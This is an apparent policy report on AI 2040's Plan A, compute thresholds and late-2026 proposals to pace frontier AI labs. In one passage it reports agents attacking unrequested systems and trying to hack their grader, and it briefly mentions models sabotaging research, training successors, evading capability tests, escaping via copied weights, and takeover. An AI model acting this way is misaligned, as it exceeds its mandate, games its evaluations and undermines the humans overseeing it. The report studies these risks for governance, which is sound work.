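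According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold tied to risk should not need to fall faster than algorithms improve. It could fall more slowly, or even rise, if society learned to cope with a given capability, for example because defenders gained more from AI than attackers. Evidence that models above the threshold were harmless would also be a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips bring more developers over the threshold without making any one model more dangerous. Raising the threshold for that reason spares small developers and regulators some work, but accepts more risk.

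The AI Act lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the threshold, but doesn't specify whether either should raise or lower it. The rule is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". On that reading, the threshold should mostly rise as the most advanced models use more training compute.

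Raising the threshold as the frontier advances makes sense for a regulator who wants to examine whatever is new, but not for one who thinks a certain capability is too dangerous to build, which is the reasoning behind MIRI's ceiling. If frontier training compute had grown tenfold, an EU official would consider raising the threshold, while an inspector enforcing MIRI's ceiling would look for violations.

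### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A relative threshold would adjust automatically, avoiding repeated decisions about where to set it. Kumar and Manning give the example of a threshold reset every three months to a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. The rule would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least that much compute. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the largest model were Grok 4, and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP if it were a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

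They expect the relative rule to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The 165 models for the fixed threshold are a cumulative total, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The medians for the fixed threshold imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, roughly three times as many as the relative rule would catch.

The steady count follows largely from their assumptions. Let T be the year's total training compute and s the share that goes to the largest run. About 90% of T goes to models within a factor of ten of that run. If their average size is m times the largest, their number is roughly

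0.9 × T ÷ (m × s × T) = 0.9 ÷ (m × s)

T cancels out, so the number of models does not depend on how fast compute grows. In the forecast, s is typically about 0.16. If the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, m is about 0.39, which gives 14 models. The count would rise if more companies could afford runs near the maximum, and fall if one company pulled far ahead.

One company's record training run would also free its rivals from their duties by raising the threshold above their models. Erben and colleagues warn that leading labs could move the threshold by revealing or withholding information about their runs. Developers would find it harder to plan, because training takes two to six months and the threshold could change in that time. A small model with much better algorithms could escape the rule entirely.

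A relative threshold may be useful for reporting, but it cannot hold the frontier back, because every larger run raises it. Making it a ban does not solve this. If governments banned runs above a tenth of the largest so far, nobody could set a new record, so the threshold would become a fixed ceiling. If they allowed runs up to twice the largest so far, each record would permit a larger one. With four rounds of training, the maximum could rise 16-fold in a year, about three times the growth developers manage without a limit. To slow developers down, the rule would also have to limit how often the maximum may rise, which would make it a growth cap.

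## A ceiling raised in steps: the AI 2040 plan

Governments could also raise a ceiling in steps, taking each step only when they thought they could control the next generation of models. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a detailed year-by-year scenario for such a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. Its main path, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

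### From a halt to superintelligence

The scenario starts in the late 2020s, when AI companies are close to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes very fast. After a series of alarming models, the US government concludes that it is losing control of events, but officials fear that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that its authors find China's agreement plausible because China's leaders have much the same fears about AI and would benefit from an enforced tie, since they are losing the race.

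The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them into licensed data centers that both sides' auditors can inspect. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies design them and a few factories can make them. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a long interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first equipment at less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

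Meanwhile, the whole world stops training new models. *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, suggests that inspectors would check that data centers run only finished models. The halt ends after long negotiations, and by 2030 the equipment for the full system is in place.

In the early 2030s, the two governments resume advancing AI under a capability ceiling, which both raise at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to people everywhere. Other countries join in exchange for data centers and a share of the wealth, though they have little real say.

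The governments would stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches top human experts. AI 2040 proposes this level because, in its view, people could still contain such a system even if it had bad intentions. The same safeguards would not contain a superintelligence. Guards would search everyone entering and leaving the data centers, and the network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people. Companies would also keep their models' written reasoning readable, which is easier without a race.

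Huge numbers of these expert-level systems then work on alignment. If they succeed, by around 2040 governments give aligned AI systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander explains that this timing is mostly for the sake of the story, and that the AI systems should take until 2100 if necessary. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

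Raising the ceiling in steps is close to the supervised scaling that MIRI's critics preferred over a halt. It also relies on capability tests, which a deceptive model might fool.

### More chips, slower algorithms

Under a ceiling on training compute, further progress has to come mainly from better algorithms. Plan A instead lets the compute stock grow while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), or fivefold, a year from 2030 to 2033, which is about as fast as frontier training compute grows today without any limit. The rate then falls to between 0.1 and 0.3 OOM, or 26% to 100%, a year. Nardo's 0.2 is in the middle of that range.

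The AI Futures Project prefers that progress come from more compute rather than better algorithms, partly because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. If most progress comes from adding chips, a small hidden cluster falls further behind over time. Governments can also count chips and, if the deal fails, destroy them, but they can't withdraw an algorithm that others already know.

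The main tool for slowing algorithmic progress is a rule that AI 2040 calls total research transparency. Companies would have to publish their training methods and show outsiders what they are running on their research clusters. Model weights and customers' data would stay private. A company that must immediately share every improvement gains little from finding one, so AI 2040 expects companies to invest less in finding them.

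The history of AI gives reason to doubt that transparency would slow progress. As one reader pointed out, much of the field's progress came from researchers who published their results, including Google's paper on the transformer. Many researchers also like to publish, so a rule requiring their employers to let them could attract talent to AI research. Co-author Romeo Dean found this point compelling when an interviewer raised it. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than transparency.

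Under both Plan A and MIRI's agreement, officials would have to decide which research may go ahead. But MIRI would forbid people to publish the banned research, while the AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly everything.

### Permits for chips and robots

Expert-level AI could design and run factories that build more robots, chips and factories. If two countries began with economies of equal size, and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first economy would be roughly nine times as large as the second after ten years. Alexander thinks this could start a new arms race. The participating countries therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and limit how fast it can expand.

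In the scenario, countries cap their total production of robots and compute at "'only' 4x annual growth", according to the text quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap of one doubling a year, but they give that figure in a passage about economic growth, which the scenario puts at around 85% a year by 2032–33. This report therefore uses the scenario's own figure of fourfold growth for robots and chips.

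In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The chip cap is about 3,000 times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. At full speed, those chips could complete about five training runs per second at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

Companies can trade permits under the cap. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000, and the reviewer would expect an even higher price. If the government sold all 80 million permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. That is close to the $45,000 "citizen's dividend" Americans receive in 2032, according to the review. Permit sales help fund this dividend, because only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Alexander gives a lower starting figure, $25,000 in 2033, but has it rise to $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

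The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. A limit per person would erode China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. American politicians might also disagree about how high to set the cap, with Democrats wanting a low one to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. The reviewer would leave robots out of the first agreement and add them a year or two later.

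Ordinary computers might eventually need permits as well. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* warns that someone could quietly buy consumer chips equal to 5% to 10% of everything produced in 2026. If consumer production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, the plan suggests either issuing permits for these chips or redesigning them so they can't train AI.

### Why not go slower?

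Alexander gives four reasons for finishing within a decade or two. The most important is that the deal could collapse. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These examples support his point that no agreement is likely to last fifty years. But they also raise doubts about Plan A, which needs the deal to last about ten years, five times as long as the Iran deal.

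One reader answered that a long pause could make the world safer by itself. Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926, and if the United States and China were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development with much less danger. But the pause would have to last most of the century, and AI 2040 predicts that it would fail well before then.

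The second reason is that some chips would stay hidden. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips from the records of manufacturers and their customers. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build military AI, and calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research.

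A reader doubted that a covert project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence when, without the deal, it would have been only about a year away, especially if every legal company has to publish its algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that the covert project would have only a tiny fraction of what a normal developer could use.

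That is plausible, but half a million H100-equivalents is still almost 30% of everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The estimate holds only if researchers cannot make up for missing compute with better ideas, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether they can. *Plan A by AI 2040* also says its author became more nervous about covert projects after reading the plan, because the plan's case relies so heavily on guesses about how much compute such projects would need.

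Alexander's third reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving. A model that needs a data center the size of a city today may eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Inspectors could not find every cluster of that size, so neither government could be sure the other was keeping its word. The same problem makes a falling ceiling harder to enforce each year. Governments could delay this problem for a while with little disruption, but Alexander thinks stopping it would take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy.

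The last reason does not appear in the scenario's main text. While the world waits for safe AI, it remains exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. As alignment research makes AI safer, these other risks eventually outweigh the benefit of waiting longer. Alexander thinks this reason alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the other three, but still decades rather than centuries.

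### Plan S, the full stop

AI 2040 also sketches other paths more briefly. In Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time, in Plan C it uses up its lead on safety work, and in Plan D it simply races. AI 2040 treats only Plan S, a shutdown of frontier AI for an unspecified period, as a serious rival to Plan A.

Under Plan S, all major nations strictly ban AI research, and computer scientists come to see it much as biologists see human cloning. Progress slows at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that a ban and a taboo would probably not be enough. Officials would find it much harder to tell banned AI research from ordinary computing than to recognise human cloning, so a tenfold slowdown would probably require massive AI-assisted surveillance. Governments would therefore have to wait until AI was good enough to enforce the ban but act before it became too dangerous,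 which may leave little time.

AI 2040 objects to Plan S mainly because the agreement would probably break down eventually. It also argues that a covert project would be a greater threat under a shutdown than under Plan A. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage, because everyone could already use expert-level AI. Under Plan S, legal AI would stand still, and a covert project that improved its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude over a decade could get far ahead of legal AI.

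A reader argued that a smarter AI built in secret would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over billions of chips and a huge robot industry. In a world without them, it would have to build from scratch, and other countries would notice. The reader also thought that governments frightened enough to shut AI down would probably not attempt a covert project, and that if one did, spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering it and most of its chips would fail after about five years. Another reader replied that each government could still gain power by cheating, even if both feared AI. The AI Futures Project admitted that it wasn't obvious which plan was better.

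The AI Futures Project conceded to one reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It said that a version in which governments also dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. It would even consider restrictions on what researchers may tell each other if politicians were willing to impose them and someone found a way to limit the harm.

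Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people would use the extra time. Some supporters of a long stop hope that gene editing or similar methods could produce much more intelligent people, who would have a better chance of solving alignment. The AI Futures Project thought that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved very quickly, because most people would want to see the first generation grow up before using such methods themselves. It also noted that many people at the leading AI companies are already highly intelligent and are racing anyway.

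Kokotajlo wants to use AI systems for the research instead. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years. Under Plan S, researchers wouldn't have that help. The help matters only if people can trust the results, and Nate Soares of MIRI thinks they probably can't. He expects people working with AI on alignment to convince themselves of wrong answers when they should honestly conclude that they need to stop.

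Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but he thinks it might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

### The risks of publishing everything

The transparency rule drew some of the sharpest criticism. One reader feared that researchers who could communicate freely would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centers useless. The reader wanted governments to treat advanced AI research like secret work on radar or nuclear weapons, with security clearances and criminal penalties for disclosure. Chinese officials would be permanently present in American labs, and American officials in Chinese ones.

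The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check companies' safety claims. Another participant argued that if only the two governments knew the efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, so the deal would still be in danger. The critic accepted that human extinction would probably still follow, but valued any delay.

A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) argues that sudden leaps that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A would make them more likely. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most measured progress depended on scale is consistent with this. But past rarity is only moderately reassuring, since a single such leap could defeat the whole system. Critics also warned that new techniques might make existing open models more dangerous, and that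 governments could later stop further publication but couldn't erase knowledge of what companies had already published.

On the other side, an employee of METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that outsiders badly need more access. For its report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies specific questions and justify each one in advance. It could not just ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. The companies could also black out parts of what they shared, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence.

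With full transparency, many outside experts could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and checking whether a company followed a rule would be almost trivial. Companies would also find it harder to give their models secret loyalties. The METR employee recognises that this is a lot to ask, because companies would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. METR is therefore working on a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

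### Regulators and algorithmic progress

If slowing AI depends mostly on regulation, regulators must be able to recognise an important improvement. One reader imagined how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training data set that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator apparently approves it. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter, although the usual benchmarks do not show it, and the paper is too general for them to fully reconstruct what the company did. The American agency has 200 staff, who must also handle complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that an ocean data center is harming fish. By the time the agency makes any progress with India's regulators, European and American companies have probably copied something like the method.

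A month later, a test suggests the method may make models more deceptive. The agency needs another month to reach the president, who then has to persuade other leaders to give up a technique everyone already uses. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and thought companies willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. The reader would rather have governments control physical things such as chips and the machines that make them.

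The example is invented, but a small agency really is unlikely to know how much a single new method contributes, since even specialists disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve overall. The METR employee thinks researchers at rival companies would help, because they have the expertise to recognise a violation and an incentive to report it. That works when only one company breaks the rules, but in the reader's story the rivals had already copied the method, so they had good reason to keep quiet.

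### If superintelligence is not near

Many critics reject the premise of the plan. The writer Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, and thought the two sides had intuitions about superintelligence that neither could explain to the other. Ramez Naam argues that AI companies get steeply diminishing returns, which makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone improbable. In his view, governments would be introducing authoritarian controls to deal with a made-up threat.

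*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the authors' forecasts but accepts that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. It replies to Naam that limits on the use of chips fall far short of tyranny, and that critics should say how a free society would stay in control of machines more capable than people.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he did not know which side was right about the future of AI. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic. If enough of these occurred by a certain date, the skeptics would become more open to a slowdown. Each side could accept this agreement because each expected events to prove it right. The agreement would be hard to enforce, since people have already ignored many things they once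 considered clear warnings.

The scenario partly addresses the skeptics' objection, because its governments act only after a series of alarming models has convinced them. If AI stalled before then, there would be no deal and little harm. The greater risk is that AI stalls after the deal. Governments would then have halted training, exposed trade secrets and placed nearly all AI chips under inspection to prevent something that was not about to happen. They could still relax a capability ceiling that no model was close to reaching.

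Kokotajlo's median forecast in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but he thought governments were unlikely to respond as the plan recommends. AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo has since revised his estimate, according to Lawfare. Even if governments adopted the plan, he thought the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

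## Proposals of late 2026 to slow the leading labs

In July 2026, the month AI 2040 appeared, employees of the leading AI companies called on the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a more modest request than a treaty, since they wanted the means to slow down if they had to. The signatories now number 1,386 and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 proposal to limit capability growth.

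The employees worried that once AI systems did AI research, capability might grow faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, they did not ask anyone to stop training, and they named no limit in FLOP or any other unit. Sutskever added that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

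Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. A pause halts AI development and restarts it later, perhaps in a worse position, while pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as society becomes more or less able to cope. Leicht also complains that nobody knows how to do this.

Most of the proposals that followed limit something other than the size of a training run. Some divide up a company's compute, some keep its newest models out of its own research, and some limit risk or capability directly. They are meant to cover what a ceiling in FLOP leaves out, such as experiments, better algorithms and research done by AI systems.

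### Dividing up a company's compute

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four measures that the United States could impose on its own companies without waiting for China. The group would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, choosing between the second and third.

The simplest proposal is a temporary stop. A company would have to use its compute only to serve outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. It could keep earning money but could not train a new frontier model. Some progress would continue, because employees could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. A company that expected the stop could also generate training data in advance.

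The government would let training resume by replacing the stop with two requirements. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so the 5% limit would be roughly a tenfold cut.

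The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. As under Plan A's transparency rule, a company that used this compute to make models more capable would have to share the results with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to its actual models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked. It assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used directly for capability research.

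The customer share has its own loopholes. A company could sell access to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with the model, and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The proposal bans both and relies on whistleblowers and on auditors with extensive access inside the company to catch violations.

In November, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposed a simpler version with a single cap on capability research. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research before the cap. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A.

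Simple arithmetic makes the estimate plausible. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% divides research compute by 4.3. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's capacity has, its research compute returns to the original level after about 15 months. Limiting the share therefore sets no ceiling on research compute, which drops sharply once and then grows as fast as before.

The plan's website, also by Dean and Larsen, explains how auditors would check the shares. A company would log all its computing in hours of chip time, along with who ran each job and what code and data it used. It would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company had mislabelled a tenth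 of the compute in that second category, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it.

Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. A company might, for example, use someone else's chips or stretch the definition of safety research. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

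Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but the world also spends longer at each level of danger. Under the baseline assumptions, moving customers' compute to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

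These numbers depend on an assumption about how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows. If safety research depends less on compute and more on human insight or on time for outsiders to examine an AI model, slowing capabilities would be more valuable than calculated.

### Why a constant share gains time too early

The AI Futures Project saw it as a drawback of its own share rule that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak.

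Suppose AI passes through three stages on the way to superintelligence, and that at full speed they take 12 months, four months and one month, because each generation of models speeds up research on the next. If a lower share of compute makes every stage take three times as long, they last 36, 12 and three months. This adds 34 months in total, but 24 of them fall in the first stage and only two in the last.

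The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down most in the last stage. It expects moving too quickly to be most dangerous then, and thinks each extra month is also more useful because stronger AI systems can help with alignment research and governance. A government could lower the share as capabilities rose, and the proposal recommends regular tests for that purpose, but a cap that began at 15% would soon leave little to cut.

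Slowing down early has some value because, while companies' security is poor, a rival can steal their best model or train on its outputs, so delaying that model also slows the rival. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying them. It concludes that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down unilaterally.

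The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin today.

### Keeping new models out of research

The third measure in the August proposals would let companies use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.

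This rule becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model nine months old is about 10 points behind the newest. If progress became three times as fast, it would be more than 30 points behind. The AI Futures Project therefore projects that, compared with the compute shares, the rule would lead to faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up AI research much also has little reason to object to the rule, since on that view researchers lose little by using an older model.

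The rule also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would get to use new models before the company's researchers did, which gives society a chance to notice problems. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as assisting AI research. Auditors would have to judge from what a model is doing, and every exemption for safety testing or monitoring would create room for abuse.

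In September, Amodei (2026) argued for a milder form of the same idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably in the summer of 2026. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them.

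Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and then agree with each other on limits. Finally, he proposed that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors, which then build their own, without people being involved or able to understand the process. Anthropic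 has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The phrase "much more capable" is vague, so a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and claim that none of them triggered the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) has a good solution, which is to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small improvements would add up until they crossed the threshold. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving swarms or very long tasks, take longer to find.

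In that design, developers could keep training a model while it waits. Blocking further training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. Because training can continue, the wait slows the use of AI to do research but not the training itself.

### How many days the waits would gain

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects. The table gives the median delays, along with Larsen and Dean's estimate for the compute cap.

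| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on capability research | 1 year to the intelligence explosion |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same model, so their results are not independent confirmation. The real delays could be quite different, and Lifland already assumes, generously, that companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every small improvement.

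The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because each generation starts helping with research late, which delays the next. It is still short because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one. Even 126 days is about a third of the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". A nine-month wait would come closer, though at some commercial cost.

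Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland estimates a net delay of only two to three days, the smallest figure in the table, because Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting and improving their methods, with help from AI systems. The later run can therefore start with better methods than an earlier one would have had. In the model behind the estimate, this makes up for nearly all of the lost time.

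Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The delay may be longer still if large pretraining runs matter more than the model assumes, and OpenAI's recent progress gives some reason to think they do. But Amodei presented the delay less as a way to gain time than as a chance for Anthropic to improve its security and alignment work before the run. Six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrived only days later.

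The waiting period and the compute cap could also be combined. Lifland and Dean, writing under their forum names in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), rate a cap as about as good as a wait or slightly better. They would ideally have both, since a cap slows research at once and a wait has more effect later. If one were much easier to enact, they would push for that one.

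### A monthly limit on risk

In August the AI Futures Project considered all these rules imperfect substitutes for a limit on risk itself. Under its fourth measure, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will lead to an existential catastrophe. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below about 1% a month.

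The figure comes from an example. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that AI takes over. The group thought regulation might lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months take that risk 54 times, and

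1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

But a slowdown makes the period longer. If the period lasted another year, the companies would take the risk 90 times, and the total risk would be about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% a month.

The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Yet the group warns that companies might struggle to meet even the 1% limit, because AI would change so quickly during an intelligence explosion.

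A risk limit would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for going slowly. For example, a company that caught its model trying to influence the next one could withdraw the offending model or switch to a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. Companies could also speed up when they had strong evidence of safety.

The proposal depends on the assessors, however. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI takeover to within one percentage point, and companies would pressure anyone who tried. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder if the same share of compute applied to every company.

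By December the AI Futures Project had come to prefer caps on research compute for now. Lifland wrote that arguments over judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland nevertheless supported Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk, because the alternative is to trust the companies to decide.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

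In 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of AI capability but did not specify a unit for measuring it. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on common limits based partly on it (Pachocki 2026).

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a piece of text). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

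Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower scores, a limit on capability would forbid companies to go below a certain score.

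Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing between about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

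Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly draw on intelligence gained by learning to predict a huge body of text. Progress in prediction should then show how generally capable models are becoming, whether people or AI systems did the research. Companies would promise not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

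Limiting perplexity instead of FLOP has the advantage that regulators would not have to guess how fast pretraining methods improve or keep lowering a ceiling to match. If a better algorithm or better data lets a company reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model is just as close to the perplexity limit as before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reaction from a METR employee, who called perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

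But perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that by this measure OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more useful. Nearly all the improvement in that time came from post-training and from teaching models to reason. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so even an exact limit would leave companies unsure what they were permitting.

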